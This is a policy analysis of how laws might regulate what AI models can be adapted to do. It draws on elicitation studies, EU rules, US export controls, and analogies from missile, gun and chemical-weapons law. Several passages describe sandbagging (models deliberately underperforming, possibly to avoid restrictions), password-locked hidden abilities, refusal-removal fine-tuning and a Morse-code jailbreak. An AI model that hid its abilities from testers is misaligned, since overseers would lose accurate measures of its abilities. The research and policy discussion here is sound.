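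A hacker can usually tell at once whether an exploit has worked, and may earn enough from it to pay for many attempts. But Wei, Stroebl and colleagues note that repeated attempts work best when the attacker can start again from the same position, as when searching for flaws in a downloaded program. A live system may lock an account or block an address after several failures. More computation within one long attempt can still help. In UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance kept rising with the token budget, and raising it from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent.

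There is much less evidence about biological and chemical weapons. A person with 256 proposed laboratory procedures can't test them all quickly, and may not recognize the one that would work. Reinforcement learning is also harder to apply when a computer can't grade the answers. The flat results on HealthBench fit this reasoning, but answering health questions is a poor proxy for laboratory work. Distillation, added documents and specialized tools depend less on automatic checking, so they may matter more here than extra attempts. None of these studies measured a compute-equivalent gain on a task involved in making a weapon.

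Laws also name the evasion of human control. Larger token budgets let models work on complex tasks for longer, which could make such behavior more effective if it occurred. On one software test that UK AISI cites, a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that would have taken a human engineer weeks. But the ability to work longer doesn't show that a model would deceive its operators or resist being shut down, and these experiments tested for neither.

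## Whether latent capability can be measured before release

To apply a rule on latent capability, testers have to adapt the model themselves and measure how well it performs. Their best score is only a lower bound, because someone else may later find a better method. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. It mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions when asked in Morse code. Nobody discovered this until after the system's release.

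### Why a failed test proves little

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies that evaluate AI models, argues that a claim about capabilities is "really just a claim about a testing configuration" if it leaves out the testers' elicitation methods, such as their prompts and tools. A law that relies on test scores should therefore make developers report what the testers tried.

A model may also do worse on a test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this could happen. A dishonest developer could train a model to fail a regulator's tests, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions from inspectors. Careless safety training could accidentally have the same effect by suppressing an ability without removing it. A future model might also deliberately underperform, for instance to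 avoid restrictions.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

The best-documented attempt to measure latent capability before release is probably OpenAI's 2025 study of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open-weight models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the researchers assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good reinforcement learning software, specialized data and at least $1 million for computing, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. They then did what such an attacker might do.

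The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, with little loss of general ability. They then trained the model further in biology, using specialist questions and teaching it to make better use of web searches. For hacking, they trained it on 264 practice problems from security competitions.

They compared the results with three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. For biology they used a version of o3 that does not refuse requests, to approximate what an attacker could get by evading its safeguards. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

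Training raised the biology scores substantially, partly because the model no longer refused to answer. The modified model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and trailed it on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average. It was generally the best of the open models, though often by a small margin.

The training made little difference to hacking performance. Scores on professional-level problems rose slightly, within the margin of error, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The researchers tried other methods, including fine-tuning on successful solutions, but none raised scores by more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level problem to solve 75 percent of them. OpenAI's internal safety advisory group concluded that gpt-oss-120b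 had not reached the High level in either field, and the company released it.

The researchers acknowledge that their estimate may be too low for several reasons. Their training data were limited and included no real undiscovered software flaws. They used simple scaffolds, and they did not train the model on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Restoring those documents might not have helped much, since gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, whose training data OpenAI had not filtered in the same way.

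OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models without giving them the same hostile training, so it underestimated what attackers could get from those models and probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. A critic could also object that the company chose the attacker, ran most of the tests and set the level that counted as dangerous.

### Hiding an ability to see whether testers find it

When a test like OpenAI's finds no dangerous ability, nobody can check the result against a known answer. Researchers have instead tested elicitation methods by hiding an ability they know a model has and seeing whether the methods recover it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to restore the hidden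 performance without the password.

On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Poor demonstrations recovered only part of it, however many there were. This could be a problem for tasks that a model does better than any person, because nobody could write good demonstrations of them. Testers who can grade answers but not write them can use reinforcement learning. It often worked in these experiments, but failed when the locked model's answers were so bad that there was almost nothing to reward.

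Taylor and colleagues, most of whom work at UK AISI, studied the problem with a game. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other team had to identify those two. After 160 hours of work without permission to train the models, it had classified only one of the five correctly, missing one of the password-locked models and wrongly flagging all three normal ones. With another 80 hours and permission to use fine-tuning, it classified two correctly.

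Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration restored full performance in both locked models, but the testers still did badly because the same training sometimes improved normal models too, and they couldn't tell a recovered ability from a new one. A rule on latent capability largely avoids this problem, since it covers what people can get from a model whether the ability was hidden or added. The distinction between hidden and added abilities matters mainly if the government wants to punish a developer for cheating.

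A more serious limitation is that the demonstration had to come from the task being tested. Training the models on other tasks, or only to stop refusing, did not restore the hidden ability. Greenblatt and colleagues likewise found that examples from an area where a model was not locked helped little. Testers may therefore need expert examples of dangerous work to test for a weapons-related ability, and these examples are hard to obtain and must be kept secure.

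*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) includes an experiment based on the biology tests in OpenAI's gpt-oss study. The paper found that models trained to hold back could resist reinforcement learning, but that fine-tuning on worked examples quickly recovered the ability. This doesn't show that gpt-oss held anything back. But OpenAI relied mainly on reinforcement learning and tried fine-tuning on worked examples only for hacking, so a stricter version of its study would use both methods for both biology and hacking.

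Some newer techniques change a model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its weights. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) describes one that compares this activity when a model is answering well and when it is underperforming, then sets a few key values to those from the good answers. On eleven password-locked models, the technique closed 94 to 101 percent of the gap in scores, about as much as fine-tuning did. It failed on models that also had circuit breaking, which disrupts internal processing again at every step.

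To find the right values for the password-locked models, Le and colleagues had to supply the password, which a real tester would not have. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes an alternative that does not require the password, in which testers write the first words of the model's answer. This recovers part of the ability and gives testers something to compare with the locked behavior.

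Researchers deliberately hid the ability in all these experiments, and an ability that became hidden in some other way might be harder to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues found, for instance, that small models locked from the start of their training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterward. The experiments also test only whether elicitation can recover what a model can already do, not what months of further training could add. They are still good evidence that a credible test should include fine-tuning on the dangerous task itself.

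### What the EU code and company policies require

The EU has one of the most detailed published standards for elicitation. Its Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers of models with systemic risk can follow it as a recognized way to meet their duties under the AI Act. The safety chapter, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* site, requires developers to use "at least state-of-the-art techniques" to reduce the chance that testers miss an ability or that a model deliberately underperforms. Its examples include fine-tuning, scaffolding and extra inference compute. At a minimum, testers must match the elicitation skills of likely misusers and the conditions in which customers are likely to use the model.

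In practice this is a test of latent capability, although it applies only after the law has selected a model by other means. The chapter doesn't specify how much money or skill developers should assume misusers have. Each developer makes that assumption itself when it writes its risk scenarios, so two companies could test similar models while assuming very different attackers.

Developers must also leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires the margin to account for improvements in capability after the assessment, for weak elicitation and for safeguards that people might get around. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be, but a developer has to explain its choice in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

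Companies' own policies tend to be vaguer. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes commitments to test whether models are approaching dangerous levels of ability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded such policies on whether companies give reasons to think their elicitation matches an attacker's. One policy got half marks because it listed suitable methods, including fine-tuning, but offered no evidence that they would match what attackers could do.

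Some policies specify when a company must test again. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) reports that Anthropic's policy in November 2025 called for full testing after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better methods) or after six months of fine-tuning. These triggers limit how much the company's own work can improve a model between tests. They are less useful as a safety margin for what outsiders might do, because a single technique such as reasoning training can improve a model more than a fourfold increase in compute would.

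### Choosing an attacker and a budget

A test of latent capability has to assume how much time and what resources an attacker has. Goemans and colleagues would base these assumptions on a threat model, which describes who might misuse the model and how, but they concede that a developer may still not foresee everything users will manage to do.

Lawmakers who want to define the attacker themselves could follow the EU's Code, which does so for the theft of model weights. Under the Code, companies should consider outside attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The Code's rules on elicitation don't use this definition, but a regulator could write a similar one for people who adapt models.

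The choice of budget can determine which models the law covers. The following example uses invented scores for two models on a test of dangerous ability, with the legal threshold at 50.

| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Measured capability, as supplied | 20, not covered | 52, covered |
| Latent capability, $1,000 budget | 45, not covered | 53, covered |
| Latent capability, $100,000 budget | 60, covered | 55, covered |

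Every rule covers Model B, but only the rule with the largest budget covers Model A, which is the more dangerous of the two at that budget. If the legislature is mainly worried about hobbyists, it can reasonably leave A out. If it is worried about well-funded criminals, the first two rules miss the more dangerous model.

Suppose that between $1,000 and $100,000, A's score rises by the same amount each time the budget grows tenfold. That is 7.5 points for each tenfold increase, so A reaches the legal line at:

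$1,000 × 10^(5/7.5) ≈ $4,600

A law would therefore exempt A if it set the budget at $4,000 but cover it at $5,000. Lawmakers have to set a cutoff somewhere, but they should base it on the resources of the people they want to stop, because a round number chosen for convenience could easily give the opposite result.

A safety margin could also bring A under the rule. With a $1,000 budget, a margin of 5 points would be enough, but a rule based on measured capability would need 30 points. It would then cover every model that scored 20 or more, including many that nobody could make dangerous for $100,000.

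The table also assumes that the testers found the best method at each budget. If they spent $100,000 on A and reached only 48, the law would exempt a model that a better team could raise to 60. A developer that tests its own model has little reason to keep trying after a score of 48. The law should therefore let a regulator reject a test because the elicitation was weak, even if nobody has shown that the model can score higher.

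### Who should pay for the tests

Finding out what an attacker could do with $100,000 can cost much more than $100,000. The attacker may be able to follow a published method and pay for a single training run, whereas testers have to work out which method is best. Trying ten methods at $100,000 each costs $1 million, before paying for staff time or expert data. A company that spent $100 million training a model can afford this, but most universities can't.

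It is reasonable for large developers to bear most of the cost, since they profit from the release and know the model best. The EU's Code largely takes this approach. It requires developers to give testers enough computing power, staff and engineering help, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. It suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most tests. Developers must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or they searched early and found nobody qualified.

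An outside evaluator can still depend on the developer for access. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that OpenAI gave outside assessors early versions of GPT-5 but required them to get approval before publishing pre-release results. When evaluators study a model after its release, the EU's Code normally limits any delay in publishing their results to 30 business days.

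Alternatively, developers could fund testing through a fee to the regulator, which would choose the testers. This would prevent developers from picking a lenient evaluator. The regulator would need enough expert staff to choose well and to check the work. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, similarly concludes that California will need to strengthen its ability to evaluate AI. The state's SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management and relies on government to verify what they disclose.

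Smaller developers need a cheaper way to show that a full test is unnecessary. Under the EU's Code, a model can qualify for lighter treatment if it scores no higher than a model already judged safe on a set of quick benchmarks and there is no known difference that would materially raise the risk. But if both models are tested only as supplied, the comparison can miss a model that is unusually easy to improve. Model A, with an initial score of 20, would seem safe next to a safe model that scored 30. If the comparison included a standard $1,000 fine-tuning run, A would score 45, which would show that it needed a closer look.

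### When to repeat them

The EU's Code requires developers to complete a full assessment before putting a model on the market. They must update the assessment if further training, new tools or more inference compute materially changes what the model can do, or if better test methods suggest that the original result was materially wrong. Developers generally have to send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months.

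Goemans and colleagues would go further and have developers watch public leaderboards, code repositories and social media for new techniques, then retest models already in use. They also want better forecasts of how much ability a test has probably missed. They think forecasting is most promising for gains from inference compute, which are starting to follow regular trends, and harder for scaffolds. Developers can't yet rely on such forecasts for important safety decisions.

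Retesting comes too late to stop the release of an open-weight model, so its developer has to allow for future improvements in the first test. One way is to use a larger budget than the one in the law.

Suppose the law is concerned with what someone could do for $1,000 at any time in the next two years, and testers expect the cost of adapting a model to fall fivefold in that time. They should then test the model with:

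$1,000 × 5 = $5,000

Model A would reach the legal threshold in this test, although it would pass a test limited to $1,000. The fivefold figure is also invented, and a new technique could prove any such forecast wrong.

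## How older laws treat goods that can be converted to dangerous use

A developer can run a careful test of latent capability and still not know whether the law covers its model, because the law has to define how much adaptation counts. Lawmakers faced this problem long before AI. A satellite launcher can become a missile, and a starter pistol can become a working gun. They have used four main approaches:

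| What the law looks at | Example | What makes it workable |
|---|---|---|
| The maker's purpose, or the item's suitability | Missile parts on export lists | Design records and engineering knowledge |
| A physical limit | The range and payload of rockets | Well-understood physics |
| The effort of conversion | Guns that someone could "readily" convert | A familiar example and an agency that gives rulings |
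| The holder's purpose | Toxic chemicals | Quantities that inspectors can check |

### The wording of export lists

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an informal association of 35 countries that coordinate their controls on missile exports. Its *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) lists the goods they control and defines the phrases that describe them.

An item is "specially designed" for a missile only if it has no other function or use. "Designed or modified" is broader and covers a product whose properties suit it to a particular application, even if it has other uses. A titanium-coated pump designed for a missile counts, although a factory could also use it to pump corrosive fluids. "Capable of" is broader still, because it ignores what the maker intended. Any memory circuit built to military specifications is "capable of" working in a guidance system, whether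 or not anyone configured it for one.

No general-purpose chatbot would be "specially designed" for hacking, and neither would a model fine-tuned to write exploits if it could also fix ordinary bugs. "Designed or modified" would cover the fine-tuned model but not the original model it was made from. "Capable of" would also cover the original if it could already write exploits. None of these phrases clearly covers a model that can't do the task without further training, so "could be easily modified" in Biden's order was broader than all of them.

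Purpose tests suit missile parts because engineers design many of them for a known job, and an exporter can check the design records. Training records reveal much less about a general model, which learns to find flaws in software partly by learning to write code. *Mind the Gap* (2024) argues that AI systems have no distinct software or hardware components that a government could restrict without also impeding ordinary computing.

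The annex also exempts general-purpose software that is "in the public domain", meaning anyone who has it may pass it on freely. Many open-weight models would qualify, even though they are the easiest models to alter. An exemption like this is reasonable once software has spread, but it does not address the decision to publish.

### Trading a rocket's payload for range

The Missile Technology Control Regime's strictest rules apply to complete rockets that can carry a payload of at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometers. Members apply a strong presumption against exporting them.

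A manufacturer could try to avoid the threshold by advertising a modest range. Under the annex, governments therefore consider how far a rocket could fly if its user reduced the payload to gain range. They base the estimate on the rocket's design, assume full tanks and the trajectory that carries it farthest, and disregard operational restrictions and the limits of its data links. The US government's *MTCR Annex Handbook* (2017) warns that a rocket's "inherent capability" may differ significantly from the maker's specifications. For example, a launcher sold for putting small satellites into orbit might be able to send more than 500 kilograms over 300 kilometers.

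The trade-off follows from the physics of rockets. In a simplified calculation that ignores gravity and air resistance during the burn:

final speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass ÷ mass after the fuel is gone)

For a short-range rocket, range rises roughly with the square of that speed. Suppose a rocket weighs 6,000 kilograms at launch, made up of 4,000 of fuel, 1,200 of structure and 800 of payload, and its maker rates it at 250 kilometers. It falls short of the 300-kilometer threshold. It weighs 2,000 kilograms after burning its fuel, so the ratio in the formula is 3. If a buyer replaces 300 kilograms of payload with fuel, the final weight drops to 1,700 kilograms and the ratio rises to 3.53. The new range is about:

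250 km × (ln 3.53 ÷ ln 3)² ≈ 329 km

The rocket can now carry a 500-kilogram payload farther than 300 kilometers, so it meets both thresholds. A larger fuel tank would add some weight and reduce the gain. But even if the buyer left out 300 kilograms of payload and added no fuel, the same formula gives a range of about 303 kilometers.

Iraq similarly traded payload for range with its Scud missiles. A Nautilus Institute table lists the Scud B as carrying 985 kilograms for 300 kilometers, and Iraq's Al Hussein version as carrying 500 kilograms for 600 kilometers. The Al Hussein's payload was 485 kilograms lighter, but the whole missile was 500 kilograms heavier, so the rest of it had gained 985 kilograms, presumably mostly fuel and a longer tank.

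An engineer can estimate the range of a converted rocket without building it, but nobody can yet estimate what an AI model could do after adaptation without adapting it. Estimates of how much reasoning training adds to a model's abilities, for instance, vary enormously from one test to another. Inference compute offers the most promising equivalent to the rocket calculation, because scores on hacking tests have risen fairly steadily as testers allowed models more tokens. A regulator could rate a model at a large token budget and disregard filters and account restrictions, much as the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) rates a rocket with full tanks and disregards operational limits.

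Physical thresholds can be hard to apply in some cases. The MTCR's older handbook chapter *Other Rocket and UAV Systems* notes that a drone's inherent capability can be harder to determine than a ballistic missile's. Governments can also reinterpret a threshold they find inconvenient. In July 2020 the United States began treating some large drones with top speeds below 800 kilometers per hour as if they belonged to the less restricted category, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *MTCR Fact Sheet* (2020). Each MTCR member makes its own licensing decisions, so no central body can overrule such a change.

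### What "readily" means in gun law

US firearms law comes closest to the wording of Biden's order. The Gun Control Act of 1968 covers any weapon, "including a starter gun", that fires, is designed to fire, or "may readily be converted" to fire a projectile with an explosive. People who sell firearms need a license and must keep records and check buyers' backgrounds.

Some companies avoided these duties by selling kits of parts that buyers finished at home. The resulting "ghost guns" have no serial numbers. Police agencies asked the federal government to trace about 1,600 of them in 2017, and four years later the number had passed 19,000. A 2022 rule from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) treats a kit as a firearm if someone could readily complete it. The factors it considers include the time, ease, expertise, equipment and cost involved, whether other necessary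 parts are available, and whether the work would damage the item.

The rule doesn't specify how much time or skill is too much, or how to weigh the factors. The Heritage Foundation's *The ATF Moves To Unilaterally Define What a Gun Is* objects that this "imprecisely weighted combination" of factors gives licensed dealers no clear line.

Manufacturers and gun owners argued that the Act could never apply to a kit, however easy it was to finish. The Supreme Court rejected that argument by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). In the Court's opinion, Justice Gorsuch inferred the meaning of "readily" from the statute's own example, a starter gun, which can't normally fire bullets because its barrel is blocked. He reasoned that since Congress listed it anyway, it must be readily convertible. Someone with no special knowledge can convert one in less than an hour with a common power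 tool.

The Court then compared the starter gun with a kit called "Buy Build Shoot". In an ATF test, a person who had never seen the kit built a pistol from it in 21 minutes, using common tools and public YouTube videos. The kit took no more time, effort, expertise or specialized equipment than the starter gun, so it met the test as well. In symbols, a kit x clearly qualifies if:

time(x) ≤ time(starter gun), skill(x) ≤ skill(starter gun) and tools(x) ≤ tools(starter gun)

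The comparison doesn't settle the case of a kit that is quicker to finish but needs a rare tool. Gorsuch admitted there would be hard cases, and compared them to the old puzzle of how many grains someone can remove from a heap of sand before it stops being a heap. At some point a kit is too incomplete or too difficult to assemble, but the Court left later cases to decide where that point is.

An AI law could similarly name a well-documented adaptation as an example, such as removing the refusals from a particular open model with a published script, and cover any model that someone could make dangerous with no more time, skill or money. A company would find this much easier to apply than the word "easily" alone. But many adaptations would be easier than the example in one respect and harder in another. Fine-tuning the genome model Evo 2 on related viruses took less than an hour of processor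 time, about as quick as converting a starter gun, but the researchers who did it knew which data to use.

### A weapon before anyone converts it

An item that can readily be converted into a gun legally counts as one only if it is also a "weapon". The Supreme Court noted that this requirement excludes industrial tools and toys, even those that fire a projectile with an explosive. The kit qualified because its purpose was obvious, notably from its name. The ATF's rule also excludes raw materials such as liquid polymer and unformed blocks of metal, although a skilled machinist could make gun parts from them.

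A general-purpose AI model has no purpose comparable to a gun's. It may be useful for biology and programming without being a weapon in any ordinary sense. The word "readily" in gun law only has to separate finished or nearly finished weapons from very incomplete ones, while "easily" in AI law would also have to separate dangerous models from the many ordinary products that share their skills.

In his dissent, Justice Thomas reproduced ATF photographs of two similar unfinished receivers. A receiver is the part of a gun that houses its firing mechanism. The rule covered only the one that came with drill bits and a jig, a guide that shows where to drill. Thomas objected that separate objects can't turn a piece of metal into a firearm. The majority didn't decide how much weight the ATF could give to jigs and instructions.

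A developer that publishes fine-tuning scripts and specialist data with a model's weights is in effect supplying a jig for adapting the model. A law could reasonably take this into account, since the developer controls what it publishes. But other people can later publish equally useful scripts, which the developer can't control.

Thomas also warned that if the law treats an object as whatever someone could turn it into, the AR-15 rifle might count as an unfinished machine gun, because people can convert one with metal as simple as a coat hanger. Millions of owners could then face criminal liability. The majority replied that machine guns fall under a different statute with different wording. An AI law could create the same problem if it applied to everyone who has an easily modified model, since many people download open-weight models for harmless reasons. Limiting the law's duties to large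 developers would avoid this.

### When a law is too vague to enforce

Under the US Constitution, a court can strike down a law as "void for vagueness" if ordinary people can't tell what it prohibits, or if its standards are so loose that they invite arbitrary enforcement. Courts generally tolerate more vagueness in civil rules for businesses than in criminal laws, so a requirement to report a model would be easier to defend than a law that punishes releasing one with prison.

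When the Justice Department published the ATF's rule in the Federal Register (2022), it cited decisions going back to 1971 in which courts had rejected vagueness challenges to "readily". In one from 2015, gun owners challenged a New York law on ammunition magazines that someone could readily convert to hold more than ten rounds. They argued, much as critics of "easily modified" do, that ease of conversion depended on the knowledge, skill and tools of the person doing the work. The appeals court rejected the argument, noting that similar language had been in federal law since 1994 with no evidence of confusion, but a new AI law would have no such record to rely on.

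The department also pointed out that companies can send a product to the ATF and ask whether it counts as a firearm. It cited a 2013 court decision on arms exports that found a similar procedure reduced concerns about vagueness. Such a procedure would also work well for AI. Developers can already ask for a similar ruling under the June 2026 order, though only about cyber abilities. A ruling on latent capability would take much longer than inspecting a gun part, because the agency would have to either adapt the model or check the developer's attempts to do so.

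Justice Kavanaugh joined the majority in *VanDerStok* but wrote separately that the line between covered and exempt kits was "not entirely clear". He was reassured that the government can punish most violations only if they are willful, meaning the person knew the conduct was unlawful. He was more concerned about background checks, where the government must prove only that the seller knew the relevant facts. An AI law that likewise penalized only willful violations would protect a developer who made an honest mistake about how easily others could modify its model, but it wouldn't undo the release.

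In August 2026 a federal judge in Texas ruled against parts of the ATF's rule on constitutional grounds, which the Supreme Court had not considered. Defense Distributed, a company that sells unfinished gun parts, brought the case. Law360's *ATF's Ghost Gun Rule Found Unconstitutional By Texas Judge* reports that the judge found a violation of the Second Amendment, which protects the right to bear arms. According to The Hayride's *Judge sides with Defense Distributed over gun 'frame or receiver' rules* (2026), the judge also found key provisions void for vagueness. TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026) reports that the order protects the company and members of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group.

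*Frame and Receiver Ruling May Have Ramifications Beyond 'Ghost Guns'*, by the gun-rights writer Knighton (2026), argues that the decision could affect other firearms laws that use vague terms like "readily". An AI developer couldn't rely on the right to bear arms, but it could argue that a law's wording is too vague. One trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and this one is in tension with the appeals decisions that the Justice Department cited. "Readily" is therefore probably still defensible, but a legislature that wrote "easily" into an AI law without further explanation would risk a similar lawsuit.

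### Chemicals and the purpose of the holder

The Chemical Weapons Convention treats every toxic chemical, and every ingredient for making one, as a chemical weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has a type and quantity consistent with that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine and research. The definition doesn't depend on how easily someone could convert the chemical into a weapon. It also covers poisons that nobody has invented yet, so a weapons maker can't escape it by slightly changing a molecule.

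Inspectors can check whether a laboratory holds more of a chemical than its stated purpose requires. A laboratory may have good reason to keep a few grams of a nerve agent for testing protective equipment, but it would struggle to justify several tonnes. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects sites and monitors compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends this system as a model for AI because it works even where harmful uses are hard to distinguish from legitimate ones and production is easy to conceal.

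The test of purpose would be useful against people who modify models. A law could prohibit anyone from fine-tuning a model to help make a biological weapon, however little compute they used, and still allow a vaccine researcher to do similar training. The test would be much less useful against the original developer, because a company that publishes a model usually has a legitimate purpose and the danger comes from what other people intend to do with it.

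The test of quantity hardly transfers to AI models. A criminal who wants more nerve agent needs more ingredients, but anyone with a model file can copy it for almost nothing, and a single copy is enough to do harm. Computing power is the nearest equivalent to a suspicious quantity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls control of chemical ingredients a strong analogy for control of computing hardware, but stresses that every such comparison has significant limitations. For adapted models, one limitation is that restoring a suppressed ability can cost less than $100 in computing, too little to stand out in any inspection.

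### When conversion keeps getting easier

New tools have also made guns easier to convert. When Congress passed the Gun Control Act in 1968, the equipment and materials needed to make a gun at home cost far too much for most people. 3D printing and stronger plastics changed that over about fifty years, whereas methods of adapting AI models can improve noticeably within a year.

A word like "readily" can therefore bring a product under the law even if neither the product nor the law has changed. A company can then stop selling its gun kits, but the publisher of an open-weight model can't withdraw the copies people already have. An AI law should specify the date as of which ease of modification is judged. The release date would be fairest to developers, provided they also had to allow for improvements they could reasonably expect.

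If a rule used a number instead of "easily", the number would still need updating. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, US export controls in the 1990s defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial computers soon reached the limit, so the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly. The measure itself later became obsolete, which left the controls "ineffective at best" for several years. A dollar limit on modification would also become outdated, and a US agency can take several months to several years to change a rule through the usual public comment process.

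The paper also describes a law that applies based on whether something is familiar, rather than on a measurement. Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act, any chemical missing from an official list counts as new and needs clearance before anyone manufactures it. An AI law could similarly cover models that regulators don't yet understand and stop covering them once they do. But almost every fine-tuned copy would count as new, and a better method of adaptation could make even a familiar model dangerous.

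Encryption may be a closer comparison to AI than any physical product. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) notes that encryption and AI both consist of algorithms that run on general-purpose hardware, and that both have many legitimate uses and can protect people as well as harm them. It suggests that AI controls might by default resemble those governments have applied to encryption. That precedent is discouraging for anyone hoping to restrict published models, because the United States relaxed most of its export controls on encryption around 2000, after the software had spread widely.

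## What the export controls of 2025 and 2026 showed

The United States has applied dual-use export controls to AI models twice. In January 2025 the Commerce Department added the weights of the largest closed models to its list of controlled goods. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to two of its models. The 2025 rule defined its limits in detail, but nobody enforced it. The 2026 order took effect the evening it was issued and lasted 18 days. It was not based on a published standard.

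### Entry 4E091

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) in the last days of the Biden administration. Most of the framework was about advanced chips, but it also created control entry 4E091, which covered the weights of any AI model trained with 10^26 operations or more.

A company would have needed a license to send such weights to any other country. BIS expected to approve licenses for 18 places, including Canada, Japan and Taiwan, and to refuse them for everywhere else. Companies based in the United States or those 18 places would have been exempt if they met security conditions. The entry also covered weights trained abroad on chips made with US technology.

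BIS's reasons were partly about latent capability. It noted that people who have a model's weights can more easily remove its safeguards, and that a terrorist group that obtained the weights might permanently gain all the model's capabilities. But it used training compute as a "reasonable proxy" for performance and promised to consider better measures as they appeared. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations because less powerful models were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers.

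The entry explained how to count. For a simple model that uses every parameter on every piece of training data:

operations = 6 × parameters × pieces of data

For each training token, producing an output takes two operations per parameter, and working out how to correct it takes four. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would therefore take 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and the model would fall under the entry.

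### What the entry left out

The entry didn't apply to published weights, however capable the model. BIS judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being, and it knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Because the rule didn't restrict publishing, a company that could not get a license to send its weights to one foreign customer could apparently have posted them online for everyone.

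BIS also wanted to exempt closed models weaker than the best open one, since nobody would bother to steal them. This put a version of marginal risk into a published rule. The regulatory text did it through compute. Officials would estimate N, the number of operations needed to match the best open model on common benchmarks using the most efficient published methods. The entry would not cover a closed model trained with fewer than N operations, so the working threshold was:

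threshold = the larger of 10^26 and N

N made no difference at first, because no known open model had used that much compute. If someone had later published a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to match, closed models below that figure would have become free to export. A release by a foreign company would have had the same effect. Under the text, N was not to fall as training methods improved, so that exporters would have some certainty.

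### Further training of open models

The last exemption was for people who adapt open models. Someone could train a published model further and keep the result closed without needing a license, as long as the extra training stayed within an allowance:

allowance = the larger of 2.5 × 10^25 operations and 25 percent of the base

The base is "the training 'operations' defined in Note 2", which is confusing because the entry has two notes numbered 2. One describes N, and the other is a technical note that defines "operations" as those used in initial training and any later training. The drafters probably meant N, since it is a definite quantity and its note comes directly after the allowance.

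The preamble gives the fixed figure as 2 × 10^25 instead of the 2.5 × 10^25 in the regulatory text, which is what binds exporters. The difference could have decided whether a company needed a license. Suppose the best open model took 8 × 10^25 operations, and nobody could have matched it with fewer. A company trains it with another 2.2 × 10^25 and keeps the new weights private. The total is 1.02 × 10^26, which is over the threshold. A quarter of the base is only 2 × 10^25, so the fixed figure sets the allowance. The company needs no license under the regulatory text, but would have needed one if the preamble's figure applied. Once the base reaches 10^26, a quarter of it is at least 2.5 × 10^25, so both versions give the same answer.

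The allowance measured only how much compute someone added, not what the training did. A start-up that removed an open model's refusals or taught it chemistry with 10^23 operations would have used 1/250 of the limit. The EU's one-third rule has the same gap, though in the export controls the gap was consistent with the decision not to restrict open models. Anyone abroad could have downloaded the original model and done the same training.

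### Counting the model behind a distilled one

The entry handled distillation more thoroughly than any of the state laws passed since. If more than 10 percent of a developer's training operations used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer had to count the operations used to generate that data. If that model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it.

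Suppose a company trains a closed model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, uses another 2 × 10^24 to have it write answers, and trains a small model on those answers with 9 × 10^24. The small model falls far below California's threshold, but entry 4E091 would have covered it, because the total under that rule would have been 1.31 × 10^26 operations. If the company had published the large model, the total would have dropped to 1.1 × 10^25.

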